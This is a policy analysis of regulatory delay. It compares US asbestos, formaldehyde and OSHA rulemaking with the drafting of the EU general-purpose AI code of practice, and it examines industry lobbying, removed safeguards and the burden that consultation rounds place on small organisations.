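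In June 2025 the Trump administration told the court hearing challenges to the asbestos ban that it would delay and review the rule. Three weeks later the EPA dropped the plan, Borst (2025) reported in *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. Lynn Dekleva, an EPA official who had previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, told the court that the agency no longer intended to change the rule through notice and comment "at this time". It would instead consider giving companies further guidance on protecting workers.

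The challenges continued before the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban. Industry groups thought the new rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and health groups thought it did not go far enough. At the hearing on 1 June 2026, the judges asked almost exclusively about standing, the right to bring a case, which requires showing a concrete injury. Borst (2026), in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, and Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026) describe judges pressing all sides for evidence of standing.

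On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026) held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had established standing. The industry associations had barely addressed standing in their opening brief and had not shown which affected companies were their members. The union described thousands of exposed workers but, as Gelman explains, named none. Gelman calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal.

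It did so without any judge deciding whether the EPA had justified it. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had ruled against the EPA on the merits of a similar rule, on the solvent methylene chloride. That rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court threw out both the rule and the risk finding it was based on. The EPA must now reconsider the matter. The 2016 reform removed one obstacle to the EPA's rules, but courts can still strike them down.

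The harm done in the years between the two asbestos bans is hard to measure because asbestos diseases take decades to develop. Sass and Rosenberg put asbestos deaths in the United States at 10,000 a year, but many of these people were exposed before 1989, so a ban that took effect then would not have saved them. People who breathed the fibres in the 1990s or 2000s may only now be falling ill. Neither the 2024 rule nor the court's decision deals with the asbestos already in older buildings.

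### Workplace standards and ordinary slowness

The history of workplace rules suggests that regulatory delay often has ordinary causes, although companies could appear to cause most of it in the histories of formaldehyde and asbestos. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. GAO measured the time from the first public notice that OSHA was working on each subject to the publication of the final rule. It also interviewed officials and outside experts about the causes of delay.

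The OSHA standards took an average of seven years and nine months, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, four and a half years passed before OSHA published a proposal.

| Decade | Standards completed | Average months from first notice to final rule | Average months from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |

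The averages probably understate the delay because they exclude unfinished standards. OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and one for beryllium since 2000, and neither was complete when GAO reported. The fall in the average after 2000 is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because OSHA completed fewer than half as many standards as in the decade before.

The people GAO interviewed most often blamed the delays on additional procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict judicial review. Most of the additional requirements date from 1980 or later. OSHA must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each affected industry. Its officials said that designing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year, and that consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. The agency gathers much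 of its evidence by visiting workplaces, usually with the employer's permission.

OSHA's priorities change with its leaders. The political appointees who run the agency typically stay about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to an ergonomics rule, instead of the usual five or so, and work on other standards suffered. It finished the rule a year after proposing it, and Congress then overturned it.

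Courts examine OSHA's evidence more strictly than most other agencies' evidence. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene because OSHA had not found that existing exposures posed a "significant risk". The agency now generally prepares a numerical risk assessment for each health standard. It later tried to save time by setting or updating limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule. That rule took 15 months, the shortest time of the 58 standards, but an appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again.

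OSHA's emergency procedure was no easier. The agency can impose a temporary standard at once if workers face "grave danger", but it has to replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine such standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down all or part of five. One of the five lowered the limit for asbestos in 1983. OSHA estimated that it would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA had not tried to issue another emergency standard by the time of GAO's study.

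Most of these causes come from government rather than industry tactics. Congress, presidents and judges added the requirements, often to protect small firms or improve the evidence, and OSHA has too few people for the work. But GAO identified the causes through interviews and did not measure how much time each one added. It also did not try to separate obstruction from ordinary work within a step. An employer may refuse a site visit to hide something or because it is busy, and OSHA loses the same information in both cases.

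The law and its timing can affect how long a rule takes as much as the difficulty of the science does. OSHA completed its own formaldehyde standard in 3.4 years, between 1984 and 1987, long before the EPA's dispute over leukaemia. GAO found that standards with a timetable from Congress or a court took about half as long as others.

### New chemicals, where the seller has to wait

A company must notify the EPA before making a new chemical. For decades, it could usually go ahead if the agency did nothing within a set period. Sass and Rosenberg complained that most of the 22,000 chemicals introduced after 1976 reached the market with little or no safety data. Since the 2016 reform, the EPA has had to decide on each new chemical before the company can go ahead, and industry now complains about the delay.

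In *Industry is Scapegoating EPA for New Chemical Review Delays*, EDF argues that manufacturers cause delays by sending incomplete applications and then revising them (Doa, 2023). The EPA must then repeat some or all of its risk assessment, which adds several months. According to agency data, the EPA has had to revise or redo many assessments, some as many as five times.

Doa also looked at the first 100 applications of 2022. In October 2023 about two thirds were still open, and more than half of those were waiting for the company to act. Of the open cases with the EPA, about a third were being revised in some way. These figures undermine the claim that the EPA alone is responsible, but they do not show who caused each wait. An application may be with the company because the company left something out, or because the EPA asked for something new. EDF supports strict reviews, and 100 applications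 from one year are a small sample.

Waiting costs money for a company that cannot sell a chemical without EPA approval, but the company may still have good reason to revise its application. New information about how workers will handle the chemical, for example, could persuade the EPA to drop a restriction that would reduce sales for as long as the product is on the market. Avoiding that restriction may be worth a few more months of review.

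### What carries over to AI

Companies can sell most AI systems while officials study the risks, as with the older chemicals. AI developers also hold much of the evidence, as employers do in OSHA's case. The danger from an AI model, like the cancer risk from a low dose of formaldehyde, often has to be inferred from indirect tests. A developer can reasonably ask whether a model that gives dangerous help in a test would do so in ordinary use, just as chemical companies ask whether tumours in mice predict cancer in people, and each such question can justify another study.

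The burden of proof is less similar under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on whole categories of models and systems, so the European Commission does not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous before its provider must assess the risks. The asbestos litigation is a closer guide to what could happen if Congress required a US agency to show an "unreasonable risk" before restricting each model.

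The greatest difference from AI is that a chemical does not change while its assessment is pending. The formaldehyde that the EPA assessed in 2024 was the same substance it began studying in 1998, and research from any year in between still applied. For the same reason, the long delay over TCE could end with stronger evidence. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and some findings about a model lose their value when its successor appears, though knowledge of how to test models or how people misuse them lasts longer.

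An average OSHA standard took 93 months, which is a very long time in AI. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall about a million-fold in 93 months. No one can safely extrapolate that far, but even a much slower rate would leave a rule written around today's models badly out of date. If a regulator studied one AI model for as long as the EPA studied formaldehyde, the developer would probably withdraw the model long before the study was finished.

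## Successive drafts of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had about seven months to finish it and took a little over nine. Even nine months is very short compared with the history of formaldehyde and asbestos regulation. The text changed a good deal between drafts, and the largest AI companies had asked for several of the changes.

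| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 30 September 2024 | – |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 121 |

The final text came 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May. The duties it explains still applied from 2 August, so companies had 23 days to study the final version instead of three months.

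The third draft was about a month late. *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives mid-February as the date originally expected. The European Commission's announcement of the draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), still gave May as the date for the final code.

The thirteen independent experts who led the drafting received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) said they had not had enough time to write a more detailed proposal and would need more time for consultation and deliberation. They repeated in the third draft that they would need more time.

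*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) blames the missed date partly on mounting criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Laura Caroli worked on AI policy at the European Parliament for years, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and wanted a strong code. Their explanation and the drafters' can both be true, since answering critics takes time.

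### Performance indicators

The second draft had three levels: broad commitments, measures for carrying them out, and "key performance indicators" for checking whether a company had done so. One indicator was the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another was whether outside researchers got access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The drafters called the indicators preliminary and expected to add more detail.

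Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) removed all the indicators from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and told participants not to expect any in the final code. They explained that some people had read the indicators as compulsory, which they had not intended, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

The third draft kept parts of the indicators as measures. For example, the copyright section of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) kept the idea that a company should set out its copyright policy in a single document. One rule became stricter. Under an indicator in the second draft, outside assessors could publish their findings 60 days after notifying the company. The third draft cut the longest permitted wait to 30 days, except where publication would significantly increase a systemic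 risk.

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) did not restore the indicators. It does set some exact deadlines, such as requiring a company to give the AI Office its safety framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, within five business days of confirming it. But the second draft expected companies to check every six months whether the framework was adequate and whether they were following it, while the final code allows up to twelve months between checks unless something has gone wrong or changed materially.

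Losing the indicators made companies harder to compare, but perhaps not by much. A company could have met the 100% target by defining an unacceptable level for every risk and setting each one so high that no model would reach it. A more serious loss may be the requirement, dropped at the same time, that companies define their risk levels where possible on a fixed scale comparable across companies. The drafters said this requirement contradicted companies' freedom to define the levels in different ways.

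### Outside evaluation of models

The drafters changed their position on outside evaluation more than once. The first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The testers could include the AI Office.

Model providers objected that there were few qualified evaluators, that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might amount to requiring official approval before release. Other participants wanted it to be compulsory. As a compromise, the second draft required an outside assessment of a particular risk only if the provider could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found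 no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why.

The third draft was stricter about outside assessment. If a new model was much better at hacking than its predecessors but no better at biology, the second draft might have required its provider to get outside assessment only of the hacking risk. The third required outside assessment of every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the whole model was about as safe as an existing one or was safely derived from one. In return, the drafters postponed the requirement to 2 November 2025, because providers still said there were too few evaluators. They also let a provider reject an assessor who would not protect its trade secrets.

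Industry pressure continued with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register that asked the drafters to make all outside assessment optional. It argued that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but lets them choose internal or external testing. The legal argument was serious because Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows either. The Decoder also noted that the Act does not provide for such external audits.

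The drafters nevertheless kept the requirement. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final appendix requires independent evaluators to test the model unless the provider can show that it is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies with the code, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often while evaluators are scarce. But companies had asked for a purely optional system and did not get it, even though drafting ran two months past the timetable.

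### Discrimination as a systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models must assess certain systemic risks in every case. The second draft listed five: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". For discrimination, the drafters had in mind cases such as a biased model that many companies use to automate decisions about people.

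The third draft moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to assess a risk on this list only if the provider itself judged that the risk was reasonably foreseeable for its model and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that each company had sent to EU governments. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, both papers argued in identical words that discrimination should become an optional risk. The groups concluded that the companies had coordinated. The companies may have worked together directly, or both may have copied a trade association's text.

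The drafters gave a different reason, saying that the risks they had removed from the list were serious but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. Both sides can cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers harm to fundamental rights, which supports including discrimination. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and less capable models can discriminate against job applicants too.

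The drafters' argument weakened when the EU later postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and credit systems in other parts of the Act, because leaving a risk to another rule depends on that rule taking effect on time. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply in the meantime.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, expressing "great concern" about the weaker treatment of risks such as discrimination. The drafters did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list, but they strengthened the requirement to look for other risks. Under the final safety chapter, a provider must list the risks that each model covered by the chapter could pose, analyse them and decide which are systemic, taking into account information from serious incidents and near misses. Discrimination is an obvious candidate for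 this list, since the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights. The legislators may have helped bring about this change, though the timing alone does not prove it.

### Copyright checks on third-party data

AI companies collect much of their training data from the web with automated programs called crawlers. They also obtain datasets that others have collected, and the code's drafters had to decide how carefully a company should check where such data came from.

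The first draft asked providers to make a check before signing a contract for a dataset, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024). The second draft described a fuller check. A provider would seek assurances about the copyright status of a private dataset and whether the supplier had lawful access to the works in it, then consider whether those assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, the provider would examine random samples of the data, but would not have to check every work.

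In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard reduced this to a requirement that companies make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. This check would reveal little about a collection of pirated books that someone had downloaded as complete files. The second draft's question about lawful access might have exposed such a collection.

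The final code has no check on third-party data. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers warn unlawful material could now enter training data undetected. Copyright owners can still sue, but they first have to discover that a company used their work.

Google and Microsoft had opposed the check in their lobby papers, arguing that copyright measures in the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof" by making companies demonstrate their compliance. But Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained to Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had used writers' work without asking and that writers now had to prove it. As in the American asbestos litigation, whoever has to produce the evidence is at a disadvantage, and here the companies hold most of it.

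Some parts of the copyright section became stricter while others weakened. The third draft replaced a general promise to ensure lawful access with a specific ban on getting around paywalls and similar barriers. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, calls this "a significant improvement" in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025). Digital Watch reports that the final code requires companies to exclude copyright-infringing sites from their crawling, where an earlier draft had asked only for reasonable efforts.

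The third draft kept the ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model, with an exception for open-source models. It weakened a separate commitment, from best efforts to reasonable efforts, to stop models from reproducing the works they were trained on. Corporate Europe Observatory overstates this concession by reporting that the ban itself had become a promise of reasonable efforts.

### How a signature becomes leverage

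A new drafting round lets every participant reopen points that seemed settled. In the second and third drafts, the drafters invited comments on "both new and unchanged elements". In the second, they warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily final, because they might not have reached it yet. A company that lost an argument in November could therefore make it again in January and March. A human rights group could do the same but, unlike the company, did not have the option of refusing to sign the code.

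Because the code is voluntary, the Commission needed the main AI companies to sign it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory. The participant expected the Commission to concede enough to get the signatures. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest, but its departure did not threaten the code the way a refusal by the companies would have. Other groups stayed because they feared that leaving would weaken the text.

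A company loses little by threatening not to sign while the text is still a draft. It can complain for months, see what it gets and then sign anyway. Refusing to sign the final text is more burdensome. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect a company that does not sign to need extensive effort to justify its own methods. Each additional round of drafting therefore gives companies more time to make threats with little to lose.

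Meta used this position most openly. In early 2025 it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also expressed doubts. About a week later, at an AI summit in Paris, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

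The US government also put pressure on the Commission through its mission to the EU, which sent a letter at the end of April, days before the legal deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says that the mission called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. President Trump had already threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. The Commission therefore had to consider the risk of a trade dispute as well as the merits of measures such as outside testing.

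Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU made the problem worse by measuring the code's success by its signatures. They wanted the Commission to be firmer, and point out that it could make the code generally valid without any signatures. They also think that some US companies refused to sign partly to show support for their government, in which case no change to the wording would have satisfied those companies.

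The signatures that followed give some support to this view. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by early August 2025. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety (European Commission, 2025), and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the one on safety. Meta, which had complained most loudly, did not sign despite the concessions made since December.

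The changes made after the second draft may have helped persuade Google, which had expressed doubts, to sign. But Google also had other reasons to sign, such as simpler compliance and a lenient first year. No one outside the company can know whether it would have accepted the second draft. This helps Google in the negotiation, because the Commission cannot tell a bluff from a real refusal.

Signatories will have the same leverage when the code needs updating. The drafters recommended a full review every two years, but companies are committed to an update only if they sign it.

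### The case for the changes

Companies had reasonable objections to some of the text. *Key Considerations* criticised overlapping commitments, and the drafters agreed that some overlapped. The second draft had 19 commitments for the most capable models, the third had 16 and the final code had 10. Much of this reduction came from merging commitments, so the number of duties did not fall in proportion. The paper also objected to requiring some evaluators to hold qualifications such as a PhD, arguing that no one had shown that this improved evaluations.

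The drafters defended other changes as practical. They dropped a duty to monitor models after companies retire them because it seemed hard to carry out, especially for models that anyone can download. They still asked companies to forecast dangerous capabilities, but no longer to forecast consequences such as widespread economic damage, which are harder to predict. A shorter code with fewer impractical demands may be easier to enforce.

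Some changes went against companies. The third draft increased the time for which companies must keep records of serious incidents from 12 to 36 months, after participants called 12 months too short. It also replaced a general promise to report incidents without undue delay with fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity incident.

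The final code still had value. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Caroli and Uuk also thought the late code worth having, although they regretted that it had become weaker. They noted that an association of the leading AI developers had acknowledged that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. This makes the code easier to follow, but may also mean it changed the leading companies' behaviour less than its length suggests.

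Some copyright owners disagreed. STM, an association of academic publishers, published a statement saying that "no Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". Copyright owners had reason to fear that companies would cite a weak code as proof that they respected copyright. The drafters tried to prevent this by stating that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

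### What the extra time changed

The drafters made the best-known concessions before they missed the deadline. By 11 March, more than seven weeks before the legal date, they had removed the performance indicators, moved discrimination to the optional list and cut most of the check on third-party data. A code finished on time would probably have included the same concessions, so the missed deadline cannot explain them. To the extent that lobbying caused these changes, it did so during rounds that the drafters had planned from the beginning.

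The third draft's delay may have mattered more. Meta and Google made their criticisms public in early February, a week or two before that draft was due, and the extra month gave the drafters more time to respond to them and to Virkkunen's promise. But Google and Microsoft were objecting to the second draft anyway, and the drafters had asked for comments on it by 15 January, so a third draft published on time might have been much the same.

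Changes between March and July are harder to date because the drafters published no new draft in between, so outsiders cannot tell which changes came after 2 May. The drafters deleted what remained of the check on third-party data, but they also strengthened the search for other systemic risks and the rule on copyright-infringing sites. Caroli and Uuk say that the drafters and the AI Office spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns as far as possible. Nemitz and Oueslati add that a few US companies had exclusive access to the latest text in June. The overrun is therefore a plausible cause of the data check's deletion, but the drafters could also have deleted it in April.

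The drafters also used the time to improve the code. The third draft added new ways to decide when a company should reassess a model during training, so that the decision need not rely on computation alone. The final chapter also suggests that a company could run additional tests when a model gets more computing power to use while answering. This partly fills a gap left by the Act's threshold, which counts only training compute. A code finished in December 2024 might not have addressed that gap.

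The delay affected the debate about the rules more clearly than it affected the code's text. On 30 June 2025, 33 European start-up founders and investors called the code incomplete and complained that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Three days later, the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems. One of them was Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who, according to Caroli and Uuk, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

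Caroli and Uuk answered that the duties came from the Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024, and that the code only helped companies comply. The Commission kept the August date, but the AI Office gave signatories a lenient first year. Companies might have won that leniency even if the code had been on time, but the gap of only 23 days between the final text and the first duties made it much easier to justify.

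## Consultation rounds and who can keep up with them

Every participant could object to each of the three drafts of the EU code, but doing so was much harder for some than for others. For each draft, an organisation had to read the text, compare it with the previous version, attend online meetings and write comments. That work takes a charity about as long as it takes Google, so every extra round uses up a larger share of the charity's time.

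Suppose, hypothetically, that one consultation round takes 150 hours of work and participants have three weeks to do it. A company with twenty policy staff has 2,400 working hours in that time, so the round takes about 6% of them. An organisation with two staff has 240 hours, and the round takes more than 60%. If a second consultation of the same size opens in the same weeks, the company can do both, but the small organisation has to drop one or do both badly.

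Extra rounds can still help small organisations, since each one is another chance to notice a harmful change. But an organisation that runs out of time before the last round may lose its earlier gains, because other participants can reopen any point.

### Who took part in the EU code

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". That was true by head count. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* puts industry experts at roughly 20% of participants, including those from small firms that build on other companies' models.

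Developers had better access, though, because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting, in addition to the meetings for everyone. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the AI Office scheduled the fourth for late March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory counted fifteen American companies on the reported list, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations, including charities, publishers, academics and smaller businesses, could not attend these workshops.

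On its page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission justifies the workshops by calling model providers the code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason, since providers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, but the office included it anyway, while giving providers direct access.

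The larger meetings left little room for discussion. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an app for audience questions, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, and officials sometimes avoided controversial questions. Some limits are hard to avoid in a call with hundreds of people, and voting should help the side with more participants. But a company in a workshop could explain why it thought a measure would fail and answer the drafters' follow-up questions, while participants in the larger meetings could not do this by voting.

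The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes. Without them, a writers' association could not know which arguments against a copyright measure it needed to answer. Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants, did not get one, and wrote down the names on the screen to look them up afterwards.

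Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The drafters did not announce plans for one until they released the third draft, the last before the final text. "They told us there would only be minor changes possible," said Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19.

Much of this account comes from a campaign group that relied partly on anonymous insiders, and the Commission rejects the group's conclusion. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, because the Commission's own pages describe the separate workshops for providers and show how late the civil society workshops came. The pages do not settle whether the AI Office withheld the minutes. Gardhouse and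 colleagues also conclude that industry participation significantly shaped the code.

### How much time each round allowed

The dates in the European Commission's announcements, including *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, show how little time participants had.

| Draft | Published | Days until working groups began meeting | Days for written comments |
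|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 4 | About 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 25 | 27 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 6 | 19 |

The second round's seemingly generous comment period ran over Christmas and New Year. Written comments were due on 15 January, two days before the working group on copyright met to discuss the draft. The providers' workshop was the following week, so companies could talk to the drafters after the deadline for written comments.

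The rounds were also hard to plan for. The third draft, expected in mid-February, came in March, and Corporate Europe Observatory says the AI Office gave no warning. An organisation with one or two people on the code might have kept February free and then had to find the time again in March. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before seeing it. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner of a "rushed procedure".

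Because the third draft was late, small organisations had to follow the process for longer, but they still had less than three weeks to respond after it was published. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out.

The available figures do not show a mass withdrawal. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft. The AI Office's closing message, in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported 18 meetings for all kinds of participants and more than 1,600 feedback responses over the three drafts. But the later rounds had several feedback forms, so one organisation could be counted more than once. A two-page comment from a charity and a detailed redraft from a company's lawyers also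 each count as one response. The totals do not show whether the same organisations responded each time.

### Complaints to the European Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about the drafting to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Their complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process, not the provider workshops. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued two of the consulting firms had a commercial interest in the rules. One, Wavestone, had agreed in 2023 to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The other, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

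The consultants mattered because hundreds of submissions arrived in each round. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firms collected questions for the meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If a summary left out a large company's argument, the company could repeat it in a workshop, but a small organisation might depend on the summary. The campaign groups did not show that any summary was biased. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that ties to technology companies do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they may be problematic from a democratic point of view.

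The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described as ongoing in spring 2026, and none of them is about the consultants.

One of the three did concern the code's content. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about their models' energy consumption, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026, fourteen months after the duties began to apply, and encouraged the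 Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). If the Commission will not correct individual passages, someone who finds a mistake after the last round may have to wait for the next update of the code.

### Whose comments change American rules

American agencies publish both the comments they receive and their final rules, so researchers can compare the two. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), political scientist Maraam Dwidar describes a study of about 350 rules proposed by some 90 federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar sampled interest groups active across the main policy subjects, found comments they had signed jointly with others, and measured how much of the wording reappeared in the final rules.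 Agencies often copy a suggested change word for word, so shared text is a reasonable sign of influence.

Dwidar found that coalitions of different kinds of organisations, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had significantly more influence than others. Coalitions gained no such advantage from including businesses, having more money, or combining groups with Democratic and Republican leanings.

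These results count against the idea that agencies simply follow the richest commenters. But the study compares coalitions that managed to comment, so it cannot show what happened to organisations that gave up earlier. Businesses lobby a great deal but were among the least active in forming coalitions, so joint comments reveal little about what a company achieves alone. Shared wording may sometimes mean the agency already agreed with the coalition, though Dwidar controlled for many other factors.

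Private meetings are harder to study this way because they may leave no text to compare. The White House records of the meetings on the EPA's chemicals of concern show who attended, but not what officials changed or held back as a result.

Dwidar's finding suggests that small organisations could cope with repeated rounds by writing comments together. Five organisations that write one comment divide the work and may have more influence, especially if they are of different kinds. But they have to find each other first, which is why the missing list of participants in the EU process mattered.

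Rachel Augustine Potter, who once reviewed draft rules at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), later studied how agencies use procedure to protect their plans. She found that agencies tended to write longer and less readable proposals when interest groups were watching closely and courts were likely to hear a challenge. Agencies also set shorter rulemaking periods under pressure from interest groups. Potter interprets this as strategy, because opponents need more time and expertise to attack a long technical rule, and a short period gives them less of both.

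A more innocent explanation for the length is that an agency expecting a lawsuit has more to explain and defend, so it would write a longer document even if it wanted everyone to understand it. Whatever the motive, a trade association can hire someone to read several hundred technical pages in a few weeks. A small charity may not be able to, so a long document meant to deter lobbyists may mostly exclude the groups that criticize them.

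### What consultation is good for and what haste removes

Officials who write a rule cannot know every business or community it will affect. When an agency copies a commenter's wording into a final rule, that wording is usually clearer or more workable than the agency's own. Dwidar adds that agencies take comments seriously partly because the groups they ignore might sue. An extra month for comments can be worthwhile if it keeps a court from suspending the rule, as happened to the EPA's air-pollution rule in *Ohio v. EPA*.

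The EU has recently had trouble with too little consultation. In November 2025, European Ombudsman Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared urgent proposals on corporate sustainability reporting, farming and migrant smuggling, according to the Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. The Commission had not fully justified the urgency to the public or recorded its reasons for departing from its own lawmaking rules. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification*, the Commission held no public consultation on the first of a series of "omnibus" laws meant to simplify EU rules, and other Commission departments had only 24 hours to respond.

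Anjinho suggested that the Commission clarify the minimum standards for consultation in urgent cases. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiries in June 2026 and welcomed the Commission's "overall constructive reply".

When officials skip a public consultation, a large company can still call officials it already knows, while a small organisation may have no other way to reach them. In July, the European Ombudsman (2026) opened a further inquiry into "reality checks", in which the Commission consults business representatives about simplifying EU law. The complainant objects that the Commission exempts these consultations from its standard transparency measures. If that is right, companies can influence a hurried proposal through meetings that others cannot easily follow.

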